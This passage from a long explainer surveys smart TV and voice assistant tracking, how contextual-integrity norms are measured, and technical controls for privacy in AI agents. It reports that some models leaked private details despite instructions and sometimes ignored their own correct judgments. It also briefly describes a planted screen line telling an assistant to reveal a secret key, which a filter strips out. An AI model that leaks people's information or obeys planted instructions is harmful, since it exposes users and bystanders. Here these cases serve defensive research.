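- **Hisense** was the target of a temporary restraining order within weeks of the suit, according to Willkie's *Texas AG obtains TRO to prevent Hisense from collecting consumers' viewing information* (2025). Its case was still pending in May, like those against Sony and TCL, the National Law Review reports.
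- **Sony** also faces a private class action. Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection* says that a federal judge in California dismissed most of it but let two claims continue.
- **TCL** faces a second state. On November 25, 2026, Nebraska accused it of selling viewing data to brokers and advertisers without a meaningful way to opt out, according to KVSH's *Attorney General Hilgers Files Suit Against TCL For Illegally Spying On Nebraskans* (2026).

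No court has yet ruled on the allegations in the pending suits. TCL told The Verge that the recognition software comes from the operating system's provider or another company, and that users choose at setup whether to turn it on. That may be accurate, but a buyer who sees TCL's name on the TV is unlikely to know which of these companies receives the data.

### When the off switch is hard to verify

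Consent screens help only if the TV applies the user's choice. Researchers at Northeastern University tested this for *Watching the Watchers*. They bought 12 TVs covering eight operating systems, played the same material on each and recorded the network traffic. They tested each TV in ten situations, including antenna broadcasts, streaming apps and a device plugged in by cable, with recognition turned on and then after opting out. They ran 5,943 experiments, about 25 for each combination of TV, situation and setting.

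*Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026) reports, based on The Verge's account of the results, that most of the TVs stopped contacting the suspected recognition servers after the opt-out. Samsung, Roku and Vizio sets still sent related traffic, and the opt-out made no difference to the Vizio's traffic. Nearly all the traffic was encrypted, so the researchers couldn't confirm what it contained.

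Vizio said the data its TVs sent was routine information such as diagnostics, not viewing data. The tests can't rule that out, but Vizio's assessors could check because they can look at the company's systems as well as the signals leaving a TV. Samsung said that its TVs stop collecting viewing data immediately after a user opts out. In the 2024 audit *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, traffic from a Samsung TV to the recognition servers did stop, but the audit tested a different model at a different time. An opt-out that worked once therefore needs another test after the software changes.

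The Northeastern researchers also found a flaw in Vidaa, the operating system on TVs from Hisense, Toshiba and other brands, that let outsiders receive recognition results from other people's sets. In three hours, the researchers collected data from more than a million TVs, including a permanent identifier for each one. Vidaa has since added a login requirement, but the messages were still unencrypted when The Verge published its report in early November 2026.

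The 2024 audit found that recognition also ran when the TV was only showing another device's output. A bank page shown from a laptop probably wouldn't match anything in a library of programs, but most people who plug in a laptop think of the TV as a screen and don't expect it to sample what it shows.

### Changes after purchase

Even a buyer who reads every setting on the first day can't rule out tracking that is added later. Vizio remotely installed its tracking software on older TVs that had been sold without it. According to Deceptive Patterns, a site that catalogs manipulative design, the notice on those TVs mentioned a new privacy policy and said that Smart Interactivity was on, but it didn't mention viewing data or link to the setting.

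In March 2016, during the investigation, Vizio sent a notice that did mention viewing data. It disappeared after 30 seconds if nobody responded, according to the complaint and *Smart TV Manufacturer Smarting After $2.2 Million Privacy Enforcement* (Rosenfeld and Hutnik, 2017). Anyone out of the room at the time would have missed it, and tracking would have continued.

Amazon was more open about a change it made in 2025. A few Echo models had let American users choose not to send voice recordings to Amazon. With this option on, the speaker turned speech into text itself and sent only the text. Amazon emailed the people who used the option to say it would end on March 28, because new Alexa features based on generative AI needed the processing power of its servers. It said fewer than 0.03 percent of customers used the option.

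Those customers could still choose not to have their recordings saved, and Amazon would then delete the sound after processing the request. For someone who trusts Amazon, this may be a small difference. Speaker owners in the 2019 survey also gave largely the same answers about transcripts as about recordings. But sound includes background voices and the speaker's tone, and customers now had to rely on Amazon to delete it, less than two years after the court order over broken deletion promises. Amazon notified them, but they could not keep the arrangement they had chosen unless they stopped speaking to the device.

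Added features can also change how people feel about a device they had accepted. The focus groups discussed assistants on phones, then speakers, and near the end watched an Amazon commercial for the Echo Show, which has a screen and a camera. In nearly every group, participants called the newer devices "creepy" without prompting. Much of the reaction was to Drop-In, a feature that lets approved contacts start an audio or video call that connects instantly.

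One participant said the difference was who starts the interaction: "If you have to trigger it, it's not creepy." Others were tired of having more to think about, such as where the camera pointed or whether they were dressed. The participants were reacting to an advertisement, and only one had used Drop-In, so some might have got used to it. The Echo Show was also a new product they could decline to buy. An update that added the same features to a speaker already in the bedroom would leave them less choice, and their reaction might well be worse.

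One participant disliked the data collection but wanted to "get the most utility out of it", because companies would collect the data anyway. As with smart TVs, continued use after an update is therefore poor evidence that people accept it.

### Early signs

Users rarely discovered these changes themselves, so builders and auditors have to look for them. The cases suggest what to watch for:

| Change | Early signs |
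|---|---|
| New recipient | More staff can open recordings than need them for their work. A supplier asks for real user data to label or debug. |
| New information type | Stored clips contain no request. The agent's notes mention people or subjects unrelated to any task. |
| Longer retention | A test recording is still in transcripts, notes, backups or training data after a user deletes it. |
| New use or sale | The name of a setting doesn't reveal what data it controls. Exports gain a field, such as an IP address, that the feature doesn't need. Related traffic continues after an opt-out. |
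| Change after purchase | An update turns on a sensor or removes a privacy setting. Its notice disappears without an answer, and the new practice starts anyway. |

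## Whose judgment the agent should follow

A builder who spots one of these changes still has to decide whose standards to judge it by. An agent could follow its user's own preference, the average judgment of people like the user, the norm of the setting, or what would be legitimate on reflection, meaning what would still seem right after carefully considering everyone's interests and the purpose of the setting. These standards usually lead to the same decision. For example, hardly anyone would object to an assistant reading out the user's own train times.

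They come apart when a parent asks the household agent to read a 15-year-old's messages and send a summary every evening:

| What the agent follows | Plausible result |
|---|---|
| The parent's preference | A summary of every conversation |
| The average judgment of similar parents | A summary of conversations with people the parent doesn't know |
| The norm of the setting | No summary, because parents ask a 15-year-old about friends but don't read the friends' letters |
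| What is legitimate on reflection | No summary, but a warning about signs of serious danger, which the teenager knows about in advance |

These answers are guesses, and other families would fill in the table differently. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe a study by Isaac Haizel and Madelyn Sanfilippo of parents who track their children's location. Expectations about monitoring varied with the child's age, the surroundings, the perceived risks and the family's relationships. Haizel and Sanfilippo warn that tracking can make parents feel certain when the data is incomplete. A model's summary has the same weakness, since the model can mistake a teenager's joke for a threat.

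The average also depends on whom the builder counts as similar. Teenagers would probably answer differently from parents, and the friends who wrote the messages are in a different position from both.

### The argument for following what people accept

Much of the survey research invites an argument like this:

1. An agent should let information flow only where the flow is appropriate.
2. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its setting.
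3. Norms are shared expectations, so what people in a setting accept reveals its norms.
4. A well-designed survey measures what people accept.
5. Therefore, the agent should allow the flows that people accept in such a survey and block the ones they reject.

The argument is attractive because builders don't have to impose their own opinions, and other people can check the result. Better surveys can reduce the sampling problems described earlier for premise 4, but the problems with premises 2 and 3 are harder to fix.

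Nissenbaum's 2019 definition is that flows preserve privacy when they conform to "legitimate" norms, and Premise 2 leaves out that word. Anyone who wants to base permissions on survey scores therefore has to show that the norms behind the scores are legitimate.

Premise 3 assumes that a norm exists. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) points out that where there is none, whether an information flow is appropriate may have no definite answer. A survey will still produce a score, but if respondents have never come across an agent that summarizes a teenager's messages, their ratings may be first reactions to the idea.

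### Acceptance without a choice

High school students can rarely refuse the software their school uses. Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 students in grades 9 to 12 about what such software collects, who sees the data and which uses are appropriate. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that most were generally comfortable with the collection and sharing of academic data for ordinary schoolwork. The students judged data practices mainly by their purpose, and often assumed that any platform the school had adopted was safe, which the researchers call a "school halo effect". Many were more comfortable with parents seeing the data than with teachers or administrators seeing it, and they worried most about other students seeing it.

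About half of them felt uneasy about software that tracks devices or monitors behavior. When these tools use AI, students may also find it hard to tell who ends up with the data.

The study concludes that some of the apparent acceptance may be compliance, because students often have to use the software. The same students might give routine data collection a high score in a survey, and a builder who relied on premise 3 would mistake that score for a norm.

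But the students distinguished clearly between coursework and surveillance, which they probably would not have done if they had simply given up. The halo effect also needs a different remedy from resignation. A resigned student needs a real way to refuse, while a trusting student needs to know what the software does. Nineteen interviews can't show how common either attitude is.

Brad Stenger and Yuanyuan Feng interviewed seven college athletes about data on their sleep, training and injuries. They suggest that athletes who trust their coaches may justify data sharing after the fact, even if they might otherwise have considered it a violation. Another project at the symposium described young people in Bangladesh and Saudi Arabia who have to share ChatGPT accounts for practical or financial reasons, which puts their sensitive questions at risk. The researchers call these "impossible choices".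 Sharing an account doesn't mean that these users accept the exposure.

In the survey on AI inferences, more resigned respondents considered the flows less appropriate, so resignation doesn't always raise ratings. It may distort what people do more than what they say is right. When people can't refuse a flow, builders should therefore treat their objections as strong evidence against it but their acceptance as only weak evidence for it. A survey can ask respondents whether they could refuse without losing anything important, and then compare those who could with those who couldn't, such as most teenagers whose parents pay for their phones.

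### Context gaming and the test of necessity

Companies can also change what people expect. Noah Apthorpe, who co-wrote the 2018 smart home survey, called this "context gaming" in a 2026 talk. According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, he meant that organizations shape users' expectations or exploit contextual cues, for instance through manipulative design, to make a questionable information flow look acceptable.

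Suppose a company names its message summaries "Family Check-In" and turns them on whenever a parent sets up a child's account. After three years, most parents might expect the summaries, and a survey might find that they approve of them. The company would have created this norm without having to argue that the summaries are good for teenagers.

Some companies have openly described their influence. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015), also by Nissenbaum, quotes a 2011 comment on US privacy policy in which Google wrote that new internet services drive "equally rapid shifts in consumer expectations and preferences". Nissenbaum observes that if a business model defines the context, the company's services shape people's expectations of privacy rather than the reverse. She would instead define the context by the sphere of social life, so family norms would apply to a family's messages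 whichever company's app the family uses.

Apthorpe proposes combining contextual integrity with data minimization, the principle in European data protection law that personal data should be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". This adds a test of whether the stated purpose requires the information flow. Marketing can change what parents expect, but warning them about a dangerous stranger still wouldn't require a summary of every chat with classmates.

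Whoever defines the purpose can also game the necessity test, because the purpose determines what is necessary. If the company says the purpose is "keeping parents fully informed", every message counts as necessary. In 2011, AT&T asked to describe its uses of data in broad categories such as "for marketing purposes". Nissenbaum cites the legal scholar Fred Cate's warning that requiring companies to state their purposes leaves "a glaring loophole" unless something limits which purposes are legitimate.

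Apthorpe argues that the two tests have largely separate weaknesses, so each can catch problems that the other misses. His case studies were Discord's age checks and Meta's use of AI to personalize advertising. His argument seems right, as long as builders treat necessity as an extra test and not a replacement. Much appropriate communication, such as a friend's holiday news, isn't necessary for anything, and Nissenbaum explicitly refuses to equate privacy with minimization.

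*Minim* (2026) shows how software can apply a necessity test. The system scores how sensitive each page element is and how necessary it is for the agent's task, then withholds unnecessary elements, even harmless ones. On a 662-item test set, it reduced leakage by about 90 percent compared with showing the agent everything. But it takes the task as given, so if the parent's task is "summarize my son's messages", every message is necessary. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues more broadly that people often reduce contextual integrity to minimization or legal compliance and leave out roles and values.

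### Norms that are unjust or out of date

A norm can be unjust even when people accept it freely, with no company influencing them. In some households, everyone accepts that a husband may read his wife's messages, and an agent that followed this norm would help him read more of them.

Nissenbaum replies that she favors existing norms only at first, presuming that they reflect a settled compromise, and that an evaluation can overturn them. She agrees that always siding with them would make her theory "exceedingly conservative". It would block beneficial new flows of information and leave no way to criticize the norms. She expects critics to call her presumption naive and to argue that norms often last because they suit the powerful. She hopes that a clear-eyed evaluation is as likely as any other method to reveal "the tyranny of convention".

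*Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (O'Neill, 2022) defends a similar presumption for technology in general. A norm may serve a purpose that its critics haven't noticed, which is a reason to learn why it exists before abandoning it.

In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, van de Poel (2022) agrees that caution is often sensible but responds that norms can also last because they serve the powerful. Changing a norm too slowly is sometimes the greater danger. His most serious objection is that a technology can reinforce an injustice without breaking any norm, so the evaluation may never begin. The husband's agent is an example, because it does only what the household already accepts. Kumar and colleagues' procedure has this gap. They say that if a practice fits the existing norms, researchers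 may not need to complete the later steps, which include the questions about power and fairness.

O'Neill (2023) answers that the approach has ways to balance caution with the need for change. Nissenbaum's concession that an evaluator can go straight to interests and values also helps, because people can then evaluate a flow that breaks no norm, though somebody has to decide to do so. A sensible rule for builders is to evaluate every flow that gives one person information about somebody they have power over, such as a spouse, employee or teenager, whether or not anyone has complained.

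Norms can also fall behind technology. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) argues that once posting photos online is normal, contextual integrity can't identify it as a violation, even though people can now use AI to turn old photos into fake pornography. This is only partly convincing, because making the fake is a new use that an evaluator can judge separately. Still, the norm about posting doesn't reflect the increased risk from old photos.

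Reflection is the remedy for unjust and outdated norms, and people are capable of it even when it goes against their own interests. In the fitness-tracker interviews that Kumar and colleagues analyze, one interviewee expected to benefit from sharing exercise data with insurers but worried that other people would be penalized, and concluded that "overall it's probably not a good trend". A survey could ask respondents both whether they would want an information flow for themselves and whether it would be fair to everyone it affects.

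### Disagreement and the limits of one default

People who reflect carefully can still disagree. Nissenbaum calls the purposes of a setting its most important feature and often its most contested. Parents may agree that a family should raise a child well but disagree about whether that means more protection or more independence.

Differences between cultures make this harder. At the 2026 symposium, Alex Chanhou Lou traced how Chinese scholars have adapted contextual integrity to local law and social norms, and considered whether privacy is an individual right or part of wider social relationships. In another discussion, participants contrasted Korean and American expectations about dating apps. Nissenbaum acknowledges that many of her examples come from contemporary life in the United States. One family may expect all the older relatives to be told about an illness, while another lets the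 patient decide who hears about it. If the user and the visiting sister follow different customs, the agent can't work out which one to apply to her diagnosis just from knowing that the setting is "family".

*Multiverse Privacy Theory for Contextual Risks in Complex User-AI Interactions* (2025) proposes a theory meant to incorporate such differences. In the theory, each privacy decision opens a separate universe with its own outcome, depending on factors such as the person's awareness, trust and settings. In practice, this means calculating the probabilities of several outcomes instead of giving a single verdict.

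Ece Gumusel and Madelyn Sanfilippo then tested the idea on 500 people with 96 scenarios about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They used the responses to generate more than 1.2 million simulated answers from a probabilistic model. The simulations show what the model predicts and how uncertain it is, but they don't add respondents. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that the model could distinguish between low, medium and high privacy risks. How appropriate a flow seemed influenced people's evaluations most, as expected given how similar the two judgments are. Answers also varied substantially between individuals and between contexts, which is a more useful finding, although the summary gives no figure for the variation.

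A larger survey would measure the average more precisely, but just as large a share of people would disagree with it. An invented example shows what this means for a default. Suppose 60 percent of people accept a flow and 40 percent reject it, and an unwanted disclosure is twice as bad as an unwanted refusal. If a refusal costs 1 point, the average cost per person is:

- allowing the flow: 0.4 × 2 = 0.8
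- blocking the flow: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

Blocking is better, even though most people accept the flow. If disclosing wrongly is *k* times as bad as refusing wrongly, allowing the flow is better only when more than *k* / (*k* + 1) of people accept it. That is 67 percent when *k* is 2 and 90 percent when *k* is 9. A majority is enough only if the two mistakes are equally bad, which is unlikely because the agent can share information later but can't take it back.

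It also matters whether acceptance varies between situations or between people. If the 60 percent is an average of two equally common situations, with 90 percent acceptance in one and 30 percent in the other, the agent can allow the flow in the first and block it in the second. The average penalty falls to (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25. If people are split 60 to 40 in both situations, separate defaults don't help, and the agent has to ask. Gumusel and Sanfilippo found both kinds of variation, so an agent probably needs defaults that depend on the situation and that individuals can change.

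Asking is worthwhile when the interruption does less harm than the better default, which here means less than 0.6 points. Asking makes most sense where people are divided, and is mostly a nuisance where nearly everyone agrees. This calculation assumes that the person who answers is the one who would be harmed. Asking the parent about the teenager's messages would only confirm what the parent wants.

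### What each standard requires the agent to know

| What the agent follows | What it has to know | What makes this difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preference | What this user wants for this flow at this moment | Users may not have decided, and past choices are hard to interpret |
| The average judgment of similar people | How a relevant group rates the flow, and whether its members could refuse | Ratings become outdated, and the builder chooses the group |
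| The norm of the setting | The setting, each person's role in it, and the condition under which the information was shared | The agent may not see or hear any of this, and several settings can overlap |
| What is legitimate on reflection | Who gains and loses, who has power over whom, and what the setting is for | People disagree about the answers, and those affected may not be present |

The user's preference is the easiest to learn, because the agent can ask. Predicting it without asking is much harder, and the models that Flemings and Annavaram tested did poorly at it. Builders can supply average judgments in advance, and a model trained on annotators' ratings learns something similar. To apply the norm of the setting, the agent needs facts about the situation that a rating doesn't contain, such as whether the person writing to the teenager is a classmate or an adult stranger.

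People, including those the flow would affect, should do the reflection beforehand rather than leave it to the agent while it is working. One contribution to an earlier PrivaCI symposium proposed "privacy mini-publics", which would use democratic deliberation to understand norms. For the message summaries, such a group would need to include teenagers as well as parents.

Each standard therefore has a different use. The user's preference can settle information flows that concern only the user. When other people's information is involved, the user should be able to make the agent stricter than the norm, but not more permissive. Survey averages are useful evidence of the norm when respondents had a real choice. Reflection should decide cases where there is no norm or the norm is in doubt.

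Parents complicate this division because they have authority over their children, and Nissenbaum accepts that a parent's consent can sometimes replace the child's. That authority is weaker over a 15-year-old than over a 6-year-old, and it doesn't extend to the teenager's friends. The agent should therefore decline to write the nightly summary, but it could offer to watch for specific dangers once the teenager knows about the monitoring.

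## Building an agent that tracks and respects the norms

A builder can apply norms when an agent takes in information, stores it, draws conclusions from it, or sends something out. Early controls prevent more exposure, but they often act before anyone can tell who might receive the information or why. By the time the agent sends a message, the recipient and the task are clear, but the model has already processed the information. For example, an agent that declines to summarize a teenager's messages may still have read all of them.

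### What enters

A filter at entry sits between the sensor and the model. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes a design for assistants that watch a shared screen, which decides separately what the model may observe, retain and say. In the paper's example, the screen shows a support ticket number, a secret access key, and a planted line telling the assistant to reveal the key. The filter passes on the ticket number, replaces the key with a placeholder and removes the planted line. The assistant may keep the ticket number in memory but not the key, and a final check holds back any reply that contains the key.

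They tested the redaction step on 480 synthetic developer screens containing 1,560 secrets and personal details. Text-recognition software read the screens first and garbled 592 of those details. The filter removed 889 of the remaining 968, or 92 percent, while Microsoft's Presidio, a tool for finding personal data, removed 58 percent. The result may not hold for an AI model that reads pictures directly, because it might recover some of the garbled details.

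The filter relies mainly on patterns, so it works best on text such as card numbers and access keys. It caught only 49 percent of people's names, fewer than Presidio did. A sentence like "My sister starts treatment on Monday" has no such pattern to match. The design includes a detector that would recognize categories of content, but the released code doesn't.

PerceptFence also leaves out most of contextual integrity. Negi and Beshane acknowledge that it uses flat content categories and doesn't model the people involved or the transmission principle. In their example, a user wants an assistant to look up a ticket by a customer's email address but leave the address out of its reply. The address should reach only the ticket system. A filter that replaces every email address with a placeholder keeps the address out of the reply but makes the lookup impossible.

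In the test, the filter kept only 76 percent of the words the task needed on types of screen that the developers hadn't used when writing the rules. It deleted the name of a stored secret all 50 times and a server's address all 45 times, although an engineer debugging that screen would be asking about them. The immediate cause was bad pattern matching, since the server's address looked like an email address. But the filter also didn't take account of the user's purpose, which would have been a reason to keep both.

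One way to account for purpose is to filter the user's data through a separate model. The dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, in which one model reduces the data to what the task needs and a second model, which sees only the result, communicates with outsiders. This suits a form or a stored profile. But according to the dissertation, information is often too entangled to separate strictly, as when an agent searches all of a user's files.

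### What the agent keeps

When PerceptFence's rules forbid remembering something, its memory gate withholds the whole context from the model for that turn. This prevents the model from retaining the information, but also from using it to help. Many people want the agent to use the information now and forget it afterwards.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI assistant something they later wanted it to forget. Many had needed advice about a relationship, their health or a legal problem. The researchers sorted the incidents into 15 categories:

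- **Records and status:** identifying details, health, finances, legal proceedings, and sensitive career information
- **Relationships:** sex and the body, romance, family, and conflicts with other people
- **Inner life and experience:** emotional vulnerability, negative self-image, trauma, and stigmatized activities
- **Background:** ethnicity and culture, and religious or political beliefs

Some boundaries depend on consequences as well as subject. A user may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job. The survey included only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, so it doesn't show how common that is. It also covered only what users had typed themselves, not what a bystander would want forgotten.

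Xu and colleagues then built FENCE, which applies the categories before anything reaches memory. All 15 are on at first, and users can switch any of them off. A small model on the user's computer labels each message. If a label matches a category that is on, the assistant can still use the conversation to reply, but the conversation stays out of memory and the app deletes it after 24 hours by default. Users can relax these restrictions for a single conversation.

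In a test with 15 people, 12 found the assistant's memory easier to understand with FENCE. Without it, only three found the memory settings, while seven asked the assistant to forget. Builders should therefore make sure that saying "forget that" in a chat actually deletes the memory.

As the Alexa case showed, deleting a recording isn't enough if a transcript survives. The agent can delete everything it made from an original only if it records where each stored note came from.

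FENCE keeps a whole conversation out of memory even if only one message is sensitive, which one participant called "not ideal" for chats that run for months. Conversations in a kitchen are even harder to handle because they have no clear beginning or end. A household agent would have to decide statement by statement what to keep out of memory.

Another approach is to separate memory by setting, so that a task opens only the part it needs. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes an abstract that offers some evidence for this, reporting that GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1 to 9.6 percent as it went from 1 to 40 tasks. An agent drafting a work email can't leak a family note it never retrieved. But some tasks cross settings, such as planning a dinner with a colleague and a sister, so each note should also record who supplied it, whom it concerns and on what condition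 it was shared.

### What the agent infers

An agent can reveal a diagnosis without mentioning it, for instance by suddenly preferring restaurants near the hospital. *It Takes Two* (2026) offers a definition that covers such cases. Let *T* be the task, *A* the information allowed for it and *D* the information not allowed. Ideally, the agent completes the task and

P(output | *A*, *D*, *T*) = P(output | *A*, *T*)

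Every output should be just as likely with the disallowed information as without it. A builder can test this by running the same request many times with the diagnosis in memory and many times without it. If the agent picks restaurants at different rates in the two sets of runs, the diagnosis is influencing the choice.

The definition assumes that somebody has already divided the information correctly. *It Takes Two* treats only the minimum information the task needs as allowed, so, like other necessity tests, it has the weakness of taking the task as given.

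The agent also needs a rule for conclusions it might store. A cautious rule is to discard them when the task ends. If the agent has to keep a conclusion, it should mark it as inferred, list its sources, and delete it when the user deletes any of those sources.

### Judging each flow before it leaves

When the agent is about to send something, it has information about the recipient and the purpose. But models that can recognize sensitive information don't reliably protect it. In *Privacy in Action*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a model directly whether information was sensitive, and it answered correctly 98 percent of the time. The same model leaked private details in 33 percent of tasks, although it was instructed to be discreet. Its written reasoning was mostly about completing the task.

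Their remedy, PrivacyChecker, is a prompt that takes the model through the following steps:

1. List every information flow that the request, the retrieved data and the history imply, with all five parameters.
2. Answer yes or no for each flow, with a short reason.
3. If the builder has supplied a guideline, such as a law, a company policy or the user's preferences, apply it.
4. Write the message, leaving out or generalizing whatever got a no.

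In their illustration, the agent may send a company the user's résumé but not the user's Social Security number. Wang and colleagues tested the prompt, without a guideline, on 493 tasks from PrivacyLens, a benchmark for agents. A model rated how helpful the agent's action was on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Leakage rate, told to be discreet | Leakage rate, PrivacyChecker | Helpfulness, before and after |
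|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 2.69, 2.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 2.58, 2.35 |
| o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% | 2.69, 2.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 39.8% | 24.2% | 2.68, 2.65 |

The models that improved most also lost the most helpfulness, though the losses were small. *Privacy Awareness for Information-Sharing Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi et al., 2025) describes an earlier method that prompts an assistant to reason about contextual integrity while filling in forms. With that method, GPT-4o had a leakage rate of 14.4 percent on the same benchmark.

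The researchers read all 36 of DeepSeek-R1's remaining failures. In 18, the model found the information flow but wrongly judged it acceptable. In 11, it judged the flow correctly but still leaked the information. It missed the flow in only three, and the other four came from problems with the automatic scoring. Writing the judgments out also reduced leakage, especially for a weaker model, Qwen3-14B, whose leakage rate rose from 15.9 to 30.6 percent without that step.

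The check can go in the agent's general instructions, inside a tool such as the one that sends email, or in a separate tool that the agent must call first. In live tests with real mail and note-taking tools, all three placements cut leakage from about 25 percent to between 5 and 9 percent, and they differed by only a few tasks.

A separate checking tool seems best for a household agent because it leaves a record that people can inspect. The builder should also make the send function refuse any text that hasn't passed the check. Checking the finished message could then catch cases like the 11 in which the model ignored its own correct judgment. The check should also cover search terms and calendar entries, since they too carry information to other parties.

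### Training a model to reason about the setting

PrivacyChecker adds a procedure to a model without changing it, whereas Lan, Inan and colleagues train the model itself in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They first wrote a prompt that makes the model decide, before it answers, whether sharing each personal detail would be necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. They then trained models to do this better using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from their scores.

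The dissertation's training data began as combinations of a type of message, one of ten areas of life, and a principle: confidentiality, proportionality or consent. GPT-4 expanded these combinations into short scenarios and then into full examples, each with details that the task required and details that the agent should withhold. Of the resulting 729 examples, 590 were for training, 66 for choosing the best version of the model and 73 for the final test.

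The score for each answer is:

R = (required details present / all required details) − (restricted details present / all restricted details)

An answer in the wrong format gets -1. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to one request, subtracts their average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. If four answers score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the adjusted scores are about 1.4, 0, 0 and -1.4. The algorithm makes answers like the first more likely and answers like the last less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior.

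The formula treats all restricted details alike, which can teach a model to reveal sensitive ones. Suppose a dinner booking requires a name, a time and the number of guests, and the restricted details are a diagnosis and a clinic's name. A message that includes all the required details but reveals the diagnosis scores 1 - 1/2 = 0.5. One that omits the number of guests but reveals nothing restricted scores 2/3, so the model learns to protect the diagnosis. Adding three trivial details to the restricted list cuts the penalty for revealing the diagnosis to 1/5, and the message that reveals it then scores higher, at 0.8. Builders who use such a score should weight the details by how much harm revealing them could do.

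On the 73 test examples, training raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that included everything required and nothing restricted from 29.7 to 48.4 percent. For Mistral-7B, the share rose from 24.5 to 73.4 percent. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives the leakage rates on PrivacyLens, which the models had not trained on:

| Model | Original | Reasoning prompt | After training | Helpfulness, in the same order |
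|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78, 1.17, 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99, 2.13, 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05, 1.29, 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37, 2.27, 2.30 |

The benefit of training is clearest in Mistral's results. The prompt alone cut leaks but made the model much less helpful, and training restored the helpfulness while keeping most of the protection. Llama's leakage rate hardly changed, though it was low from the start, partly because the model often did little to help. After training, the other three models still leaked in about a third of the tasks, so a builder would also need a check on outgoing messages.

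*It Takes Two* argues that a single score mixes up learning what to include with learning what to withhold. In its method, the model first explains why each detail does or doesn't belong in the answer. Two copies of the model then act as teachers, one given the reasons to include details and the other given the reasons to withhold them. The model in training learns, word by word, to write text that both teachers give a high probability. *It Takes Two* reports consistently better results than training on the single score. But the method uses the same synthetic examples, so any mistakes in GPT-4's lists carry over.

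*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) found that 37 of the 729 examples contradict themselves. One hotel booking lists "250 attendees" as both required and restricted. The score also depends on exact words, so a model that writes "she is having chemo" instead of "cancer" can avoid the penalty.

### Learning from people's judgments

Tamber and colleagues replaced the word lists with human judgments. Their dataset has 1,350 samples, each with a scenario and two messages an agent might send. AI models wrote the scenarios, and the researchers kept only those in which an agent had leaked something. The dataset also has 3,516 annotations from 599 people, who marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant, chose the better message and explained why.

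In one sample, an aid worker asks for an email telling a logistics officer which households need extra food rations. One message lists names, family sizes and registration numbers, as requested, while the other adds medical notes about malnourished children. The annotator preferred the first because the officer didn't need the medical notes to deliver food.

The researchers turned these judgments into a reward in two ways. In the first, they trained a reward model to predict annotators' preferences and leak labels, then used it to score new messages. In the second, they gave an untrained judge model what the annotators had written about the same scenario, as guidance for scoring new messages. In both cases, the model in training wrote four messages for each scenario. The judge compared every pair in both orders, on a scale from -2 to 2, and each message's reward was its average margin over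 the other three. Very short messages lost points, to keep the model from avoiding leaks by writing almost nothing.

The table shows the results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small model, on 200 test scenarios. A clean message neither leaks nor omits anything.

| Training | Leaks | Omits | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Word lists, as in Lan and colleagues | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
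| Trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge that sees the annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The first two rewards reduced leaks partly by making the model leave out more of what the task needed. Only the judge with the annotations reduced both leaks and omissions. The explanations seem to matter a great deal, because the same judge without any annotations made the model worse.

Two-thirds of the small model's messages still had something wrong after training. GPT-5.5, without this training, wrote clean messages 63.2 percent of the time. Tamber and colleagues trained only small models, so it isn't clear how much their method would improve a strong one. A builder who can afford a stronger model would probably gain more from using it than from training a small one.

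The annotations are also limited evidence of norms. Pairs of annotators agreed about leaks 78 percent of the time, and some of their disagreement may be legitimate. They judged strangers' information in invented scenarios. The researchers acknowledge that a reward built this way can't exactly match any one user's preferences.

### The sister's diagnosis, from lunch to dinner

Here is how these controls could work together in the household. The user has turned on a listening session to make a shopping list. Over lunch, the sister says she has cancer and is starting treatment. She adds that she can't eat raw fish for now, and asks the assistant to remember that for family meals.

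**Capture.** The speaker holds a few seconds of sound and continually overwrites it. A small model on the device checks the sound for mentions of groceries and for requests addressed to the assistant. The diagnosis is neither, so the speaker doesn't save it. The remark about raw fish is a request, so the model lets it through.

**Memory.** The agent stores the food restriction without the reason:

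- **Sender and subject:** the sister
- **Recipient:** the household's agent, on the device
- **Information type:** a food to avoid
- **Transmission principle:** she asked for it, for planning meals, and the agent checks after three months whether it still applies

The note is much less sensitive than the diagnosis, but it isn't harmless. Someone who learns that the sister has suddenly stopped eating raw fish might guess that she is ill or pregnant.

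**The request.** On Thursday, the user asks the agent to book a dinner for the two of them and two friends, and to send everyone the details. The agent opens the food notes but not the mailbox, which contains the sister's emails about her clinic. Before it acts, it lists the possible flows:

| Flow | Decision | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction, to its own choice of restaurant | Use | Rules out the sushi bar |
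| The restriction, to an online search | Stay silent | Searches for restaurants with a free table and filters the results on the device |
| The restriction, to the restaurant | Use | Writes "one guest doesn't eat raw fish", without a name or a reason |
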